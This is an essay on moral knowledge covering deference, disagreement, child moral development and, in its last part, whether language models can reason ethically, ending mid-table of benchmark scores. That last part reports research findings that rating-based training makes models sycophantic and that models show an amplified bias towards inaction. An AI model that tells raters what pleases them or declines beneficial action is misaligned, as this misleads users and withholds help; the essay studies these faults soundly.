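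Aristotle's ideal adviser is the *phronimos*, or practically wise person. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, cites his claim that a virtuous person sees what is true in each situation and serves as a measure of it, like a carpenter's rule. Aristotle thought that young people could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, because it takes experience of particular situations. He therefore advised paying attention to what experienced and older people say, even when they can't prove it. But age and experience don't guarantee wisdom, and Aristotle offers no way to identify wise people without already having some grasp of what is good. If two people who both seem wise disagree, you still have to decide which of them to believe.

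The difficulty of finding wiser people may help explain why moral deference seems odd. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, it seems suspicious because we take the other person to be no better placed to judge than we are. It would also be strange for a mathematician to defer to a colleague she considered exactly as competent as herself.

### Can a belief accepted on trust be a priori?

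Suppose a mathematician tells you that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and you believe her without seeing a proof. She knows this a priori. It may seem that you don't, because your evidence is that she said so and that mathematicians are usually right about such things, both of which you learned from experience.

Tyler Burge argued against this in "Content Preservation" (1993). When you follow a long proof, you rely on memory for the earlier steps, but the reliability of your memory is not a premise of the proof. Burge thought hearing can work the same way in conversation. You have to hear the mathematician's claim, but hearing it need not be your evidence that it is true. He held that you are entitled to accept what someone presents as true, provided you understand it and have no stronger reason not to. If he was right, experience plays only an enabling role here, as it does when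 a child learns what a promise is, and your belief can be a priori.

Chudnoff's hallucination test seems to count against Burge, because if you discovered you had hallucinated the conversation, you would no longer be justified in believing the theorem. But you would also lose your justification if you discovered you had only dreamt of proving the theorem, and a theorem you really have proved is a standard example of a priori knowledge.

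On Burge's view, you could also have a priori justification for the principle about promises because your aunt told you it is true. But you lose the entitlement to believe her if you have good enough reason for doubt, and in ethics you often know that other people would have told you the opposite. You would then need evidence that your aunt is a better judge than they are, such as her past advice. This evidence comes from experience, so your justification would be at least partly a posteriori, even though what you believe is a pure principle. There is nothing wrong with that, and McGrath argues that deference can make sense even if morality is an a priori subject.

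However we classify your belief, testimony alone can't solve the puzzle about moral knowledge. If you know about promises because your aunt told you, and she knows because her teacher told her, we still have to explain how anyone first came to know it.

### When equally careful people disagree

Suppose you and a friend each work out your share of a restaurant bill. You get £31 and she gets £34. If she is as good at arithmetic as you are and has taken as much care, you should be less confident of your answer. In *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) considers what the conciliatory view implies for ethics. On this view, you must revise your judgement when you disagree with someone you should regard as your epistemic peer, roughly someone who is as likely as you are to be right about the question.

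McGrath argues that on controversial moral questions, we have no reason to think we are less likely to be mistaken than the people who disagree with us. Ben Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that supporters of same-sex marriage and gender equality do have such a reason. You may be able to show that an opponent is wrong about the facts or has a personal stake in the answer. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone facing execution, or longing for revenge, may be unable to think objectively about the death penalty. But your opponent might find similar faults in you, and some disagreements remain after both sides have corrected their mistakes.

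Philosophers have had time to correct their moral views, but they have not converged on a moral theory. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a person good. About 32% favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and about 31% favoured consequentialism, on which only results matter. Some chose more than one. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at least about 63% of the philosophers did not favour it.

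These figures give us good reason not to adopt a moral theory on a philosopher's recommendation, though they cover philosophers in general, not only specialists in ethics. They give us less reason to distrust philosophers about particular acts, since supporters of all three theories agree that you should rescue a drowning toddler and should not torture people for fun. But philosophers disagree about some everyday questions too. In the same survey, about 48% thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while about 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

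Wedgwood argues in *The moral evil demons* (2010) that when two people still disagree because different things seem true to them, each may give special weight to their own intuitions. Your own intuition can guide your reasoning directly, so when an act seems wrong to you, you can conclude that it is. To use a friend's intuition, you must first form a belief about it, such as that the act seems fine to her and that she is usually right, and you need some reason for that belief. Wedgwood thinks you may therefore have a "fundamental trust" in your own intuitions that you need not extend to hers. Learning that she disagrees may make you less confident, but it need not make you give up your belief that the act is wrong.

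Andreas Mogensen rejects this asymmetry in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*. He argues that because you trust your own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, you must trust other people's in the same way. When intuitions simply conflict, both sides should suspend judgement. The fact that only your own intuitions can guide you directly does not seem enough to answer him. Similarly, you can see your own watch and know what your friend's shows only because she tells you, but if you have no idea which keeps better time, you should give her reading as much weight as yours.

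Mogensen's view is harder to accept when the other people are Lenman's Uggles, to whom torture seems admirable. If you may dismiss their intuitions because torture is obviously wrong, you are giving your own intuitions special weight, as Wedgwood recommends. If you may not dismiss them, meeting the Uggles should make you suspend judgement about whether torture is wrong. Mogensen could reply that billions of humans share your intuition, but that wouldn't help if there were just as many Uggles.

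His advice is more plausible for eating meat, where the people who disagree with you are often careful, kind and well informed. But even if you suspend judgement, you still have to decide whether to eat it. Enoch's duty to reduce the risk of acting wrongly may help you decide, since hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to eat a vegetarian meal.

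## How do children come to make moral judgements?

Children don't choose who first teaches them about morality. By the time you can ask whether your aunt is a good judge of promises, she and other adults have spent years telling you to keep yours. If your belief that a promise gives you a reason to keep it is only a product of that teaching, it may seem odd to call it a priori. Psychologists have studied what young children believe about right and wrong and how they come to believe it. Their findings are relevant here, but don't by themselves show what justifies those beliefs.

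### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, two pioneers in the study of moral development, thought that young children do not separate moral rules from other rules. According to Kohlberg, a child between about two and a half and six takes "wrong" to mean little more than "what adults punish". His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. From the 1970s onwards, Turiel, Judith Smetana, Larry Nucci and others told children about familiar kinds of misbehaviour and then asked questions about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the questions, which were roughly these:

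- Was it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher said it was all right?
- Would it be wrong in another school or another country, or at another time?
- Why is it wrong?

MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory* quotes part of an interview with a four-year-old girl at her preschool. She had seen John hit another child too hard, and she knew there was a rule against hitting hard. The interviewer then asked her to imagine there was no such rule.

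Most young children say that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it, and explain that it hurts. They say the same about stealing and breaking other people's things. But they think that wearing pyjamas to school, or calling the teacher by her first name, is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Most children draw this distinction by their fourth birthday, and many draw it earlier. Researchers have found the same pattern in adults, in children with autism, and in people of several nationalities and religions. Kohlberg was therefore wrong to think that young children treat all rules alike.

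Children pay attention to who made a rule and who broke it. For *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson questioned 129 children aged four to nine. The children thought it less permissible for a child than for an adult to break or change a rule. They also thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children.

Some critics object that the early studies used only schoolyard misdeeds. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked adults about whipping, slavery and other serious harms, and the answers often did not fit the pattern. For example, people were more willing to accept whipping a sailor on a ship 300 years ago than on a modern one. Other researchers have disputed the study's methods, and according to the encyclopedia entry, the question remains open.

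A second criticism concerns other cultures. Richard Shweder and colleagues questioned Americans in Chicago and Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India. The Hindus thought it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, and by a test like Turiel's they regarded this as a moral matter. Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Hindus believed fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite, which might lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. If so, the two groups may have shared a principle about harm and disagreed about the facts.

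Jonathan Haidt asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that he meant to be harmless, and whether those acts hurt anyone. In one story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. People in Recife, the poorer Brazilian city, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences. Social class made a bigger difference than city. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, argues from more recent research that moral judgement may not be a distinctive kind of judgement.

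Even if Turiel's test works perfectly, it only distinguishes moral judgements from judgements about etiquette or school rules, and does not show whether a moral judgement is true. The Hindus' verdict on the widow passes the test, as does a four-year-old's verdict on hitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry criticises some researchers for writing as though they had shown that a judgement is true when they have shown only that it is moral.

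### Babies and a puppet on a hill

If four-year-olds already distinguish moral rules from other rules, perhaps they did not learn to do so. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. Sometimes a second shape then pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper.

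Later attempts to repeat the result were mixed, so 37 laboratories ran the same experiment together, with Hamlin taking part. They published the results in 2024 as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 babies and analysed the choices of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Some saw the climber, and others saw an object without eyes go up and down the hill. About 49% of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper, as we would expect by chance. In the other group, about 56% chose the shape that had pushed the object up, which could also easily be due to chance.

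This is strong evidence that the original result, 26 babies out of 28, greatly overstated how reliably babies show the preference, but weaker evidence that they have no such preference. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a researcher in the project points out that every laboratory used the same videos, which may have been too fast or unsuitable in some other way. If so, testing a thousand babies would not help. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, which pools 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or share fairly. But larger studies found smaller effects, and the results differed between live shows and films. In *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin discusses a 2025 experiment in which five-day-old babies preferred to watch helping rather than hindering.

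Hamlin argues in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* that people are born with a moral core that shapes what they learn later. Goldman reports in *Origins of morality puppet show style* that Hamlin and her co-authors thought the babies' choices shared one crucial feature with moral judgement, since the babies were choosing between strangers who had done nothing to them. But you can watch two waiters serve other people and prefer the cheerful one without thinking that the gloomy one has done anything wrong. Even a perfectly reliable preference for helpers would not show that a baby thinks anyone ought to help.

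### Mikhail's moral grammar

In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the philosopher and legal scholar John Mikhail defends a more detailed theory of what is inborn. He thinks we are born with a moral grammar, an idea he models on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. English speakers can tell that a new sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't state the rule it breaks, and Chomsky argued that children could not learn such rules so quickly unless they were born knowing something about what grammars are like.

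On his theory, we unconsciously analyse what someone did before we judge it. In the case of the bystander who turns the trolley, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. We put the events in order: she pulls the switch, the trolley turns, it hits a worker.
2. We work out what caused what.
3. We classify the effects as good or bad. The worker's death is bad, and the survival of the other five is good.
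4. We work out which effects she aimed at, which were her means and which were side effects.
5. We check whether the act belongs to a forbidden kind, such as homicide or battery (roughly, harmful contact without consent).

Killing the worker is a homicide, so the grammar needs an exception to allow it. Mikhail uses a version of the Doctrine of Double Effect, under which an act that causes harm only as a side effect may be permissible if its good effects outweigh the bad ones and no better option is available. This allows turning the trolley but not pushing the large man.

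The argument that some of this must be inborn goes as follows:

1. People judge new cases by rules that depend on subtle distinctions, such as the one between means and side effects.
2. The examples and instructions that children receive contain too little information to pick out these rules from simpler ones.
3. So children must already have some of the information when they start to learn.

To support premise 2, Mikhail can say that most people judge the switch and bridge cases differently but few can state a principle that explains the difference, so their parents probably didn't teach them one. But a child can learn more from examples than anyone tells her, and how much more depends on how she learns.

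### The size principle

Suppose a friend has a die with either four sides or twelve, but you can't see which. She rolls it four times and reports 3, 1, 4 and 2. Either die could produce these numbers, but you should strongly suspect the four-sided one, because a twelve-sided die would probably have landed above four at least once. Statisticians call this the size principle. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support, and its advantage grows with every example.

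Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), used the principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words, to explain how children learn rules. Suppose a girl can tell apart four ways of causing harm, such as hitting and biting, and eight ways of allowing it, such as not warning someone or not fetching help. She wonders which of two rules the adults follow:

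- The narrow rule forbids causing harm, so there are 4 ways to break it.
- The broad rule forbids both causing harm and allowing it, so there are 12 ways to break it.

She then hears adults scold children on four occasions, each time for causing harm. If every way of breaking a rule is equally likely to come up, the probabilities of hearing exactly these four scoldings are:

narrow rule: (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

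broad rule: (1/12)⁴ = 1/20,736

The examples are 81 times as likely under the narrow rule. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 99% confident of the narrow one. Even if she began only 10% confident of it, she should now be 90% confident. She has inferred, without being told, that the rule does not forbid letting harm happen, because none of the scoldings was about that.

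The calculation assumes that the scoldings are a fair sample of the ways to break the rule. But adults may overlook children who merely let things happen, because such failures are harder to notice. If nine scoldings in ten would be for causing harm even under the broad rule, the chance of four such scoldings in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, compared with 100% under the narrow rule. A girl who started undecided between the two rules should then be only about 60% confident of the narrow one.

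*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which Nichols and his colleagues taught people a rule through examples of someone causing a bad outcome. The participants applied the rule to new acts that caused such outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them. They had probably learned many rules of this kind already, so they may have expected another one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, by Ayars and Nichols, tests where this expectation comes from. After people had learned three rules that forbade both causing and allowing an outcome, they tended to expect a new rule to forbid both. Similarly, if every bag you have opened contained marbles of a single colour, one blue marble from a new bag suggests that the rest are blue. The bias towards rules about acts could therefore be learned, though an inborn bias that experience can shift would also fit these results.

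In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols extends this approach to other features of morality, including the idea that some moral claims hold for everyone and others only for a particular group. On his view, people infer which kind a claim is partly from how widely others agree with it. If a child finds that everybody condemns hitting but schools differ about clothes, she has some evidence that only the rule about hitting applies everywhere. She could then give the answers that Turiel's four-year-olds gave without any inborn knowledge of morality.

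Defenders of moral grammar reply that they claimed only that learning moral rules from examples was unlikely, not that it was impossible. They add that children learn something far more complicated than "don't cause harm", since it includes self-defence, honest mistakes, provocation and the duty to rescue. The size principle also compares only rules that the girl has already thought of. It doesn't explain why she considered a rule about causing harm rather than one about causing harm before lunch, which is narrower and would fit four morning scoldings just as well. She must have found some rules more plausible than others from the start. A nativist can say that this preference is inborn, while Nichols can say that it comes from general habits of classification that have nothing to do with morality. His calculation does weaken premise 2 of Mikhail's argument, at least for the distinction between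 causing harm and allowing it.

### Are the lessons evidence?

Whichever theory of how people acquire moral beliefs is right, it does not settle whether those beliefs are a priori. People may be born with a fear of snakes, but they have to learn by observation which snakes are dangerous. A pupil who first accepts a mathematical claim on her teacher's word may later work out for herself that it is true.

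In Nichols's calculation, the scoldings are the girl's evidence, because they make one rule more probable than another. But experience can contribute to a judgement without being evidence for it. The scoldings might have given her the concepts of harm and blame, which would be the enabling role that experience plays in all a priori knowledge. They might also have trained her judgement, as lessons train a piano tuner to hear that a string is slightly flat. When the tuner hears this, her evidence is the sound of the string rather than her memories of her lessons.

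A variant of Chudnoff's hallucination test shows whether your justification for a moral belief depends on the people who raised you. Suppose you discover that all the adults who brought you up were actors in a scripted experiment. If you believe that a promise gives a reason to keep it only because everyone around you seemed to believe it, you lose your justification. You are still justified if you believe it because it seems true when you think about your neighbour waiting at her gate.

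But the discovery might give you grounds to distrust how things seem to you. A tuner who learns that her teacher's tuning fork was faulty should stop relying on her ear until she has checked it against another fork. You have a similar worry if a different script would have made it seem fine to leave your neighbour at her gate, but it is harder to say what you could check your judgement against.

### Learning that girls must not whistle

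In an imagined village in 1900, boys and girls whistle equally often. A girl hears adults scold four children for whistling, all of them girls. If the rule applied to everyone, the chance that all four would be girls would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, whereas if it applied only to girls, this would be certain. She correctly concludes that the rule is only for girls. She has reasoned just as well as the child who learned the rule about harm, but she has no reason yet to think that girls *ought* not to whistle.

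*Learning social rules* notes that Nichols and his colleagues use "rational" to describe how people form concepts. A learner can be perfectly rational in this sense and still accurately learn a bad rule. The same is true of any learner who has only other people's judgements to go on. An inborn rule could also be bad, since natural selection could have given us a rule that helped our ancestors survive whether or not it was correct.

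We can state what is missing in terms of probability. Let R be the claim that the village has a certain rule, and C the claim that the rule is correct. Learning R supports C only if

P(C | R) > P(C | not R)

That is, the rule must be more likely to be correct if the village has it than if it does not. Scoldings, however many, can make the girl certain of R without her learning whether the rule meets this condition.

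She could close the gap by finding a reason to trust the village. Sensible rules about fire and deep water would show only that the adults know what is dangerous. She can't check their *moral* judgement without using her own, and an adult choosing an adviser has the same problem. Or perhaps she may simply believe her mother, as Burge's view of testimony would allow. Her mother usually says "Hitting is wrong", which is a claim about C, rather than "We forbid hitting". But the girl gains knowledge this way only if her mother has it, and her mother will also say that whistling is wrong.

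The other way is to look for what makes the rule correct. Turiel thought children do this from the beginning. On his account, a child sees that the boy John hit is hurt and recognises from this that hitting is wrong, without needing an adult to tell her. This would explain why four-year-olds who are asked why hitting is wrong say that it hurts. If the girl in the village asks why whistling is wrong, she will probably find only that people disapprove of girls doing it. She can also ask what difference between boys and girls could justify treating them differently, and if she finds none, she has a reason to reject the rule.

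When a girl sees another child get hurt, she sees only that he is in pain. To conclude that hitting him was wrong, she must either infer it directly from his pain, as Smithies thinks people can, or rely on the principle that causing pain counts against an act. Scoldings may have taught her to notice pain and ask about it, but they can't justify the principle if she is going to use it to decide which scoldings were fair.

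## Could a machine learn what ought to be done?

Most machines that answer moral questions are language models, programs trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict text. Their developers then train them further on examples and on people's ratings of their answers. A language model is much like the girl who worked out from scoldings that girls must not whistle, because it learns almost entirely from what other people have said or approved of. She learned the rule without learning whether it was correct. Whether a machine could do better depends on how people know what they ought to do, and on what counts as success.

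### Four achievements

Suppose you tell a language model about your Thursday, and it answers that you ought to drive your neighbour to hospital. We can then ask four questions:

1. Is the verdict correct?
2. Does the model know that it is correct?
3. Does it understand why?
4. Is it disposed to act on the verdict? If it ran your diary, would it turn down the concert?

People can have some of these without the others. If you drive her because your horoscope warned you against crowds, your verdict is correct, but you don't know that it is. The husband who takes his wife's word that eating meat is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Someone else may understand why the promise matters and still go to the concert.

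In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), Seth Lazar, a philosopher whose lab tests language models, separates the last two achievements into analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He thinks each can exist without the other, since a person who is terrible at moral reasoning may still be disposed to do the right thing. He also notes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the quickest way to do so.

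### What a machine would need

If Smithies is right that people can deduce moral verdicts from non-moral facts, a machine that reasons well enough could do the same. It would need human writing to acquire the concept of a promise, as a child needs to watch people make promises, but it might need very few human verdicts. It could reach pure principles by supposing certain facts, deducing a verdict, and concluding that the verdict holds if the facts do. It would also partly understand why its verdicts were correct, since it would be responding to the promise itself. Kant's view is even more encouraging. He thought that any being who can deliberate already has what it needs to recognise the moral law, and that recognising the law can move a rational being to act. But a machine, like a sadist, could pass from "this hurts the cat" to "this is fine" without any obvious slip in reasoning.

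If some moral principles are conceptual truths, a machine that fully grasped the concept *wrong* could know them. On Boghossian's view, mastering that concept would not give it any verdicts about what is wrong, so it would also need intuitions. Whether it could have them depends on what intuitions are. If they are only inclinations to believe, as Williamson suspects, a model may have something close enough, since it is more likely to produce some answers than others. If they are conscious experiences, as Chudnoff and Bengson think, a machine without experiences has no intuitions, and even if all its verdicts were correct, it would lack the kind of justification that you have. Wedgwood's theory implies that any machine that can really think about what it ought to do has some disposition to get the answer right, but the example of the Uggles shows that this disposition might achieve very little.

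Sentimentalists hold, roughly, that moral judgement depends on emotion. Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine without feelings would be a counterexample to their view, or whether the view would gain support if a model's moral judgements involved something that works like emotion. A sentimentalist could reply to the first suggestion that a machine might learn which acts are cruel from people who do have feelings, just as a colour-blind man can learn from other people which tomatoes are ripe. The machine would then give correct verdicts, and perhaps know that they were correct, but it would still depend on those people for cases that nobody had yet reacted to.

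A machine may also need a counterpart to upbringing. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recount in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that, until recently, many researchers expected a machine to need a programmed moral theory, data about people's preferences, or some equivalent of human moral learning that nobody had yet found. They cite Peter Railton for the last idea. Lazar's essay also cites Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) in connection with the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a case. Zhu and Lazar think that predicting text, followed by further training, turned out to be enough for at least some kind and degree of moral reasoning. This does not show that upbringing is unnecessary, because the text records what people with an upbringing thought.

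A machine might instead make its judgements coherent by seeking reflective equilibrium, which a computer can do for a set of seven sentences. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), a proposal to use this method to understand human ethics computationally is misguided unless it includes an analysis of the main moral concepts. A simpler problem is that the method only strengthens judgements that already have some credibility, so the machine would still need a source for those.

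### Learning from us

A machine that learns from testimony what we ought to do has to tell better sources from worse ones. The text that models learn from contains arguments both for and against slavery. Lazar finds it puzzling that models learn good moral reasoning from text with so much bad reasoning in it. Part of the explanation is presumably that developers later reward the better answers, but then the model relies on the developers' judgement. *Governing AI through character* (2026), a study of the public documents of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds that the company's judgements often enter early, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels.

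Training models on people's ratings brings a different problem. According to *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), it has led models to give answers that please the raters at the expense of the truth, a fault known as sycophancy. Raters can check a model's arithmetic by redoing the sum, but they can check its moral advice only against their own moral judgement.

Mathematics is easier for a machine to learn in this respect, because a program can check a formal proof line by line and reject any bad step, regardless of how many people approve of it. Developers can therefore let a model attempt thousands of proofs and reward it for those that pass. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that such training works because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. They would like to do something similar in ethics by collecting good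 examples of moral reasoning and training a checker on them.

A program can check whether a moral argument is valid. But there is a valid argument from the principle of saving the most lives to the conclusion that the surgeon should kill her healthy visitor. Most people reject the principle because of the conclusion, though it would be just as consistent to accept both. The program would therefore have to assess premises too, and its standards would come from whoever chose the examples it learned from. Mathematical proofs also start from axioms that the program does not check, but mathematicians mostly agree about those. So a machine could become far better than us at mathematics without our having any comparable way to make it better at ethics. This doesn't rule out moral knowledge in a machine, since people can't check their moral conclusions in this way either.

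### Choosing a machine's concepts

Shamik Dasgupta claims that the ethics of artificial intelligence requires us to choose concepts. One reason to think so is that a company that trains a model has to decide what its labels will mean, whereas parents pass on the moral words they already use. *Governing AI through character* observes that "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different people. To train or test a model, a company has to turn these words into something it can apply, such as a score or an ordered list. Suppose its raters must mark answers as harmful. Advice to leave your neighbour at her gate and hope she finds a taxi may be harmless if only injuries count as harm, but it is harmful if letting down someone who relies on you also counts.

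Boghossian objects that the designers are already using their own concept of "ought" when they ask which normative concept the machine ought to have. So choosing a concept for the machine can't replace finding out what they ought to do.

This seems right, but Dasgupta still has a point, because designers do have to choose. He might also reply that they can simply adopt one concept, as people can make a plan without first judging it correct. But then their only objection to a rival company that built its machine around a different concept would be that they had chosen otherwise. The rival's machine would be like Eklund's imagined community, which uses "ought*". The machine could give correct verdicts about what it ought* to do, know them to be correct, understand why and act on them, and we could still have every reason to switch it off.

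### Popular verdicts and admired advice

Delphi was an early attempt to build a machine that gives moral verdicts. Liwei Jiang and colleagues first described it in 2021 and published an account of it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that Jiang's team trained a language model on five collections of moral judgements, and that other researchers later found its answers reflected liberal Western views, for example by putting personal autonomy ahead of community and divinity.

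Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism in *Discerning What Matters*. They grant that Delphi models common moral intuitions well, but deny that predicting people's judgements is moral reasoning. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat the common mistake that division always makes numbers smaller. Likewise, a Delphi trained in the village of 1900 would have told girls not to whistle. Kilov and colleagues also cite work from 2022 in which language models outscored people on ethics tests but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The 2022 researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant.

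Most tests of language models still compare their verdicts with people's. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 52 of them, or 75%, measured verdicts against some reference standard, often the judgements of paid volunteers. One problem with this is that the majority view may not even be consistent. Suppose three people agree that you ought to drive your neighbour if your promise is binding and her need is serious, and not otherwise:

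| | Is the promise binding? | Is her need serious? | Ought you to drive her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ella | Yes | No | No |
| Finn | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but a model that learned all three majority answers would contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues conclude that, outside extreme cases, testers should stop looking for a single right answer and ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. This is sensible advice for a company whose customers disagree about morality, but it helps less with the question of knowledge. Somebody has to decide which verdicts are clearly unacceptable, and in 1800 many people would not have counted the slave-owner's verdict as unacceptable. Lazar himself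 wonders whether the standard is high enough for machines much more powerful than people, since a selfish libertarian who thinks we owe strangers nothing but non-interference may count as reasonable.

Other researchers have asked people to rate a model's moral answers. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. Zhu and Lazar take the result to show that a model can rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had people rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by human writers. People rated the model's evaluations higher, and by a wider margin when the wrongdoing harmed someone than when it only broke a convention. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model's justifications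 may have been more impartial and nuanced.

The ratings show that people find such answers impressive, perhaps because the answers are good. But a fluent adviser with bad judgement would also score well.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations). Co-author Joshua May told his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for."

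Chudnoff's dog-sitter is a human example of performance without competence. He would draw the same conclusion from any premise that mentioned a dog, so we can detect his fault only by changing the premise.

Such faults are hard to find in language models because the models have probably been trained on the familiar moral puzzles and the commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) follows Haas and colleagues in calling this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. The roadmap therefore calls for new cases unlike anything in the training text. One of its examples concerns artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

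It also calls for tests that change one detail at a time. In the Thursday case, a tester could move the drive to Tuesday or ask for a shorter answer, and a competent model should not change its verdict. It should change its verdict if the hospital cancels the appointment or the neighbour's son offers to take her. Models can fail at the easier task of ignoring irrelevant changes. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply.

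A model that passed hundreds of these tests would probably be responding to the promise and the need. But the tester has to make a moral judgement about which details ought to make a difference, as Greene did when he called physical contact irrelevant. Lenman's Uggles could write similar tests in which the pain of Huggles counts in an act's favour, and an Uggle machine could pass them. Competence in this sense is therefore good evidence that a system responds to certain reasons, but it is evidence of moral knowledge only if those reasons are good. Haas and colleagues add that standards differ between cultures, so some tests may have to be culture-specific. May himself does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

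### Finding the facts that matter

A competent adviser also has to notice what matters without being told. If you told a friend about your week, she would have to pick out the promise you made from details about the weather, the concert programme and your new shoes. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost every test they surveyed gave the model a short story containing little except the morally relevant facts, so the model had little to sort through.

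Kilov and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. In their first experiment, they took 12 cases from published collections and gave them to members of the public and to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each case, the people and the models had to:

- list the features that mattered morally
- say how much each one mattered
- explain why it mattered
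- reach a conclusion
- say what else they would want to know

Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. None of the models did significantly worse than the human writers at any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at listing the relevant features, and the published estimates imply that assessors would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time, the 586 assessors who compared the answers favoured the human lists over those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by about 59% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. The models and people did not differ significantly in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

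Twelve cases are not many, and the researchers themselves had picked the human answers as the best of several. The second experiment included answers by professional philosophers, which the assessors rated no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better at this, or untrained assessors may be unable to recognise better moral reasoning. If the assessors can't recognise it, their liking for GPT-4o's answers in the first experiment is little evidence of how good those answers were.

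These models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Lazar, who worked on this study and those by Snoswell and Zhu, reports a larger study with 1,000 computer-generated cases. His group added irrelevant detail, unrelated chat or deliberate distractions to each case and checked whether models still listed the same features. The capable models, which he does not name, largely did, but a very small one with half a billion parameters failed. Lazar concludes that models have nearly solved this part of the problem for written stories, but admits that the test may be too easy. The test also measures only whether a model's list stays the same, not whether it is correct.

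A model can list the right considerations and still be swayed by irrelevant details when it weighs them. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional detail shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the order of the cases similarly swayed the philosophers' judgements.

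Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show an amplified omission bias, favouring inaction over an equally harmful or more beneficial action more strongly than people do. We can't tell from this comparison whose judgments are right. If Singer is correct, people already give too much weight to the difference between causing harm and allowing it, and the models give it even more. Someone who thinks the surgeon must not kill one patient to save five will think some of this preference is correct, but she can still object if a model recommends doing nothing when acting would wrong nobody.

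### Were the tests too hard?

Zhu and Lazar think that the sceptical studies have underestimated recent models. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which Chiu and colleagues had asked philosophers to write lists of points that a good analysis should cover. When models wrote essays about the dilemmas, even the best essays covered only about 60–75% of the philosophers' points. But you could write a good answer about Thursday without mentioning everything you know to be relevant. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' own task, which was to write the list, and used an automated judge to score how much of the philosophers' list each one captured. These are some of the scores, out of 100, on a sample of 100 dilemmas:

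| Model | Its own list | Its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
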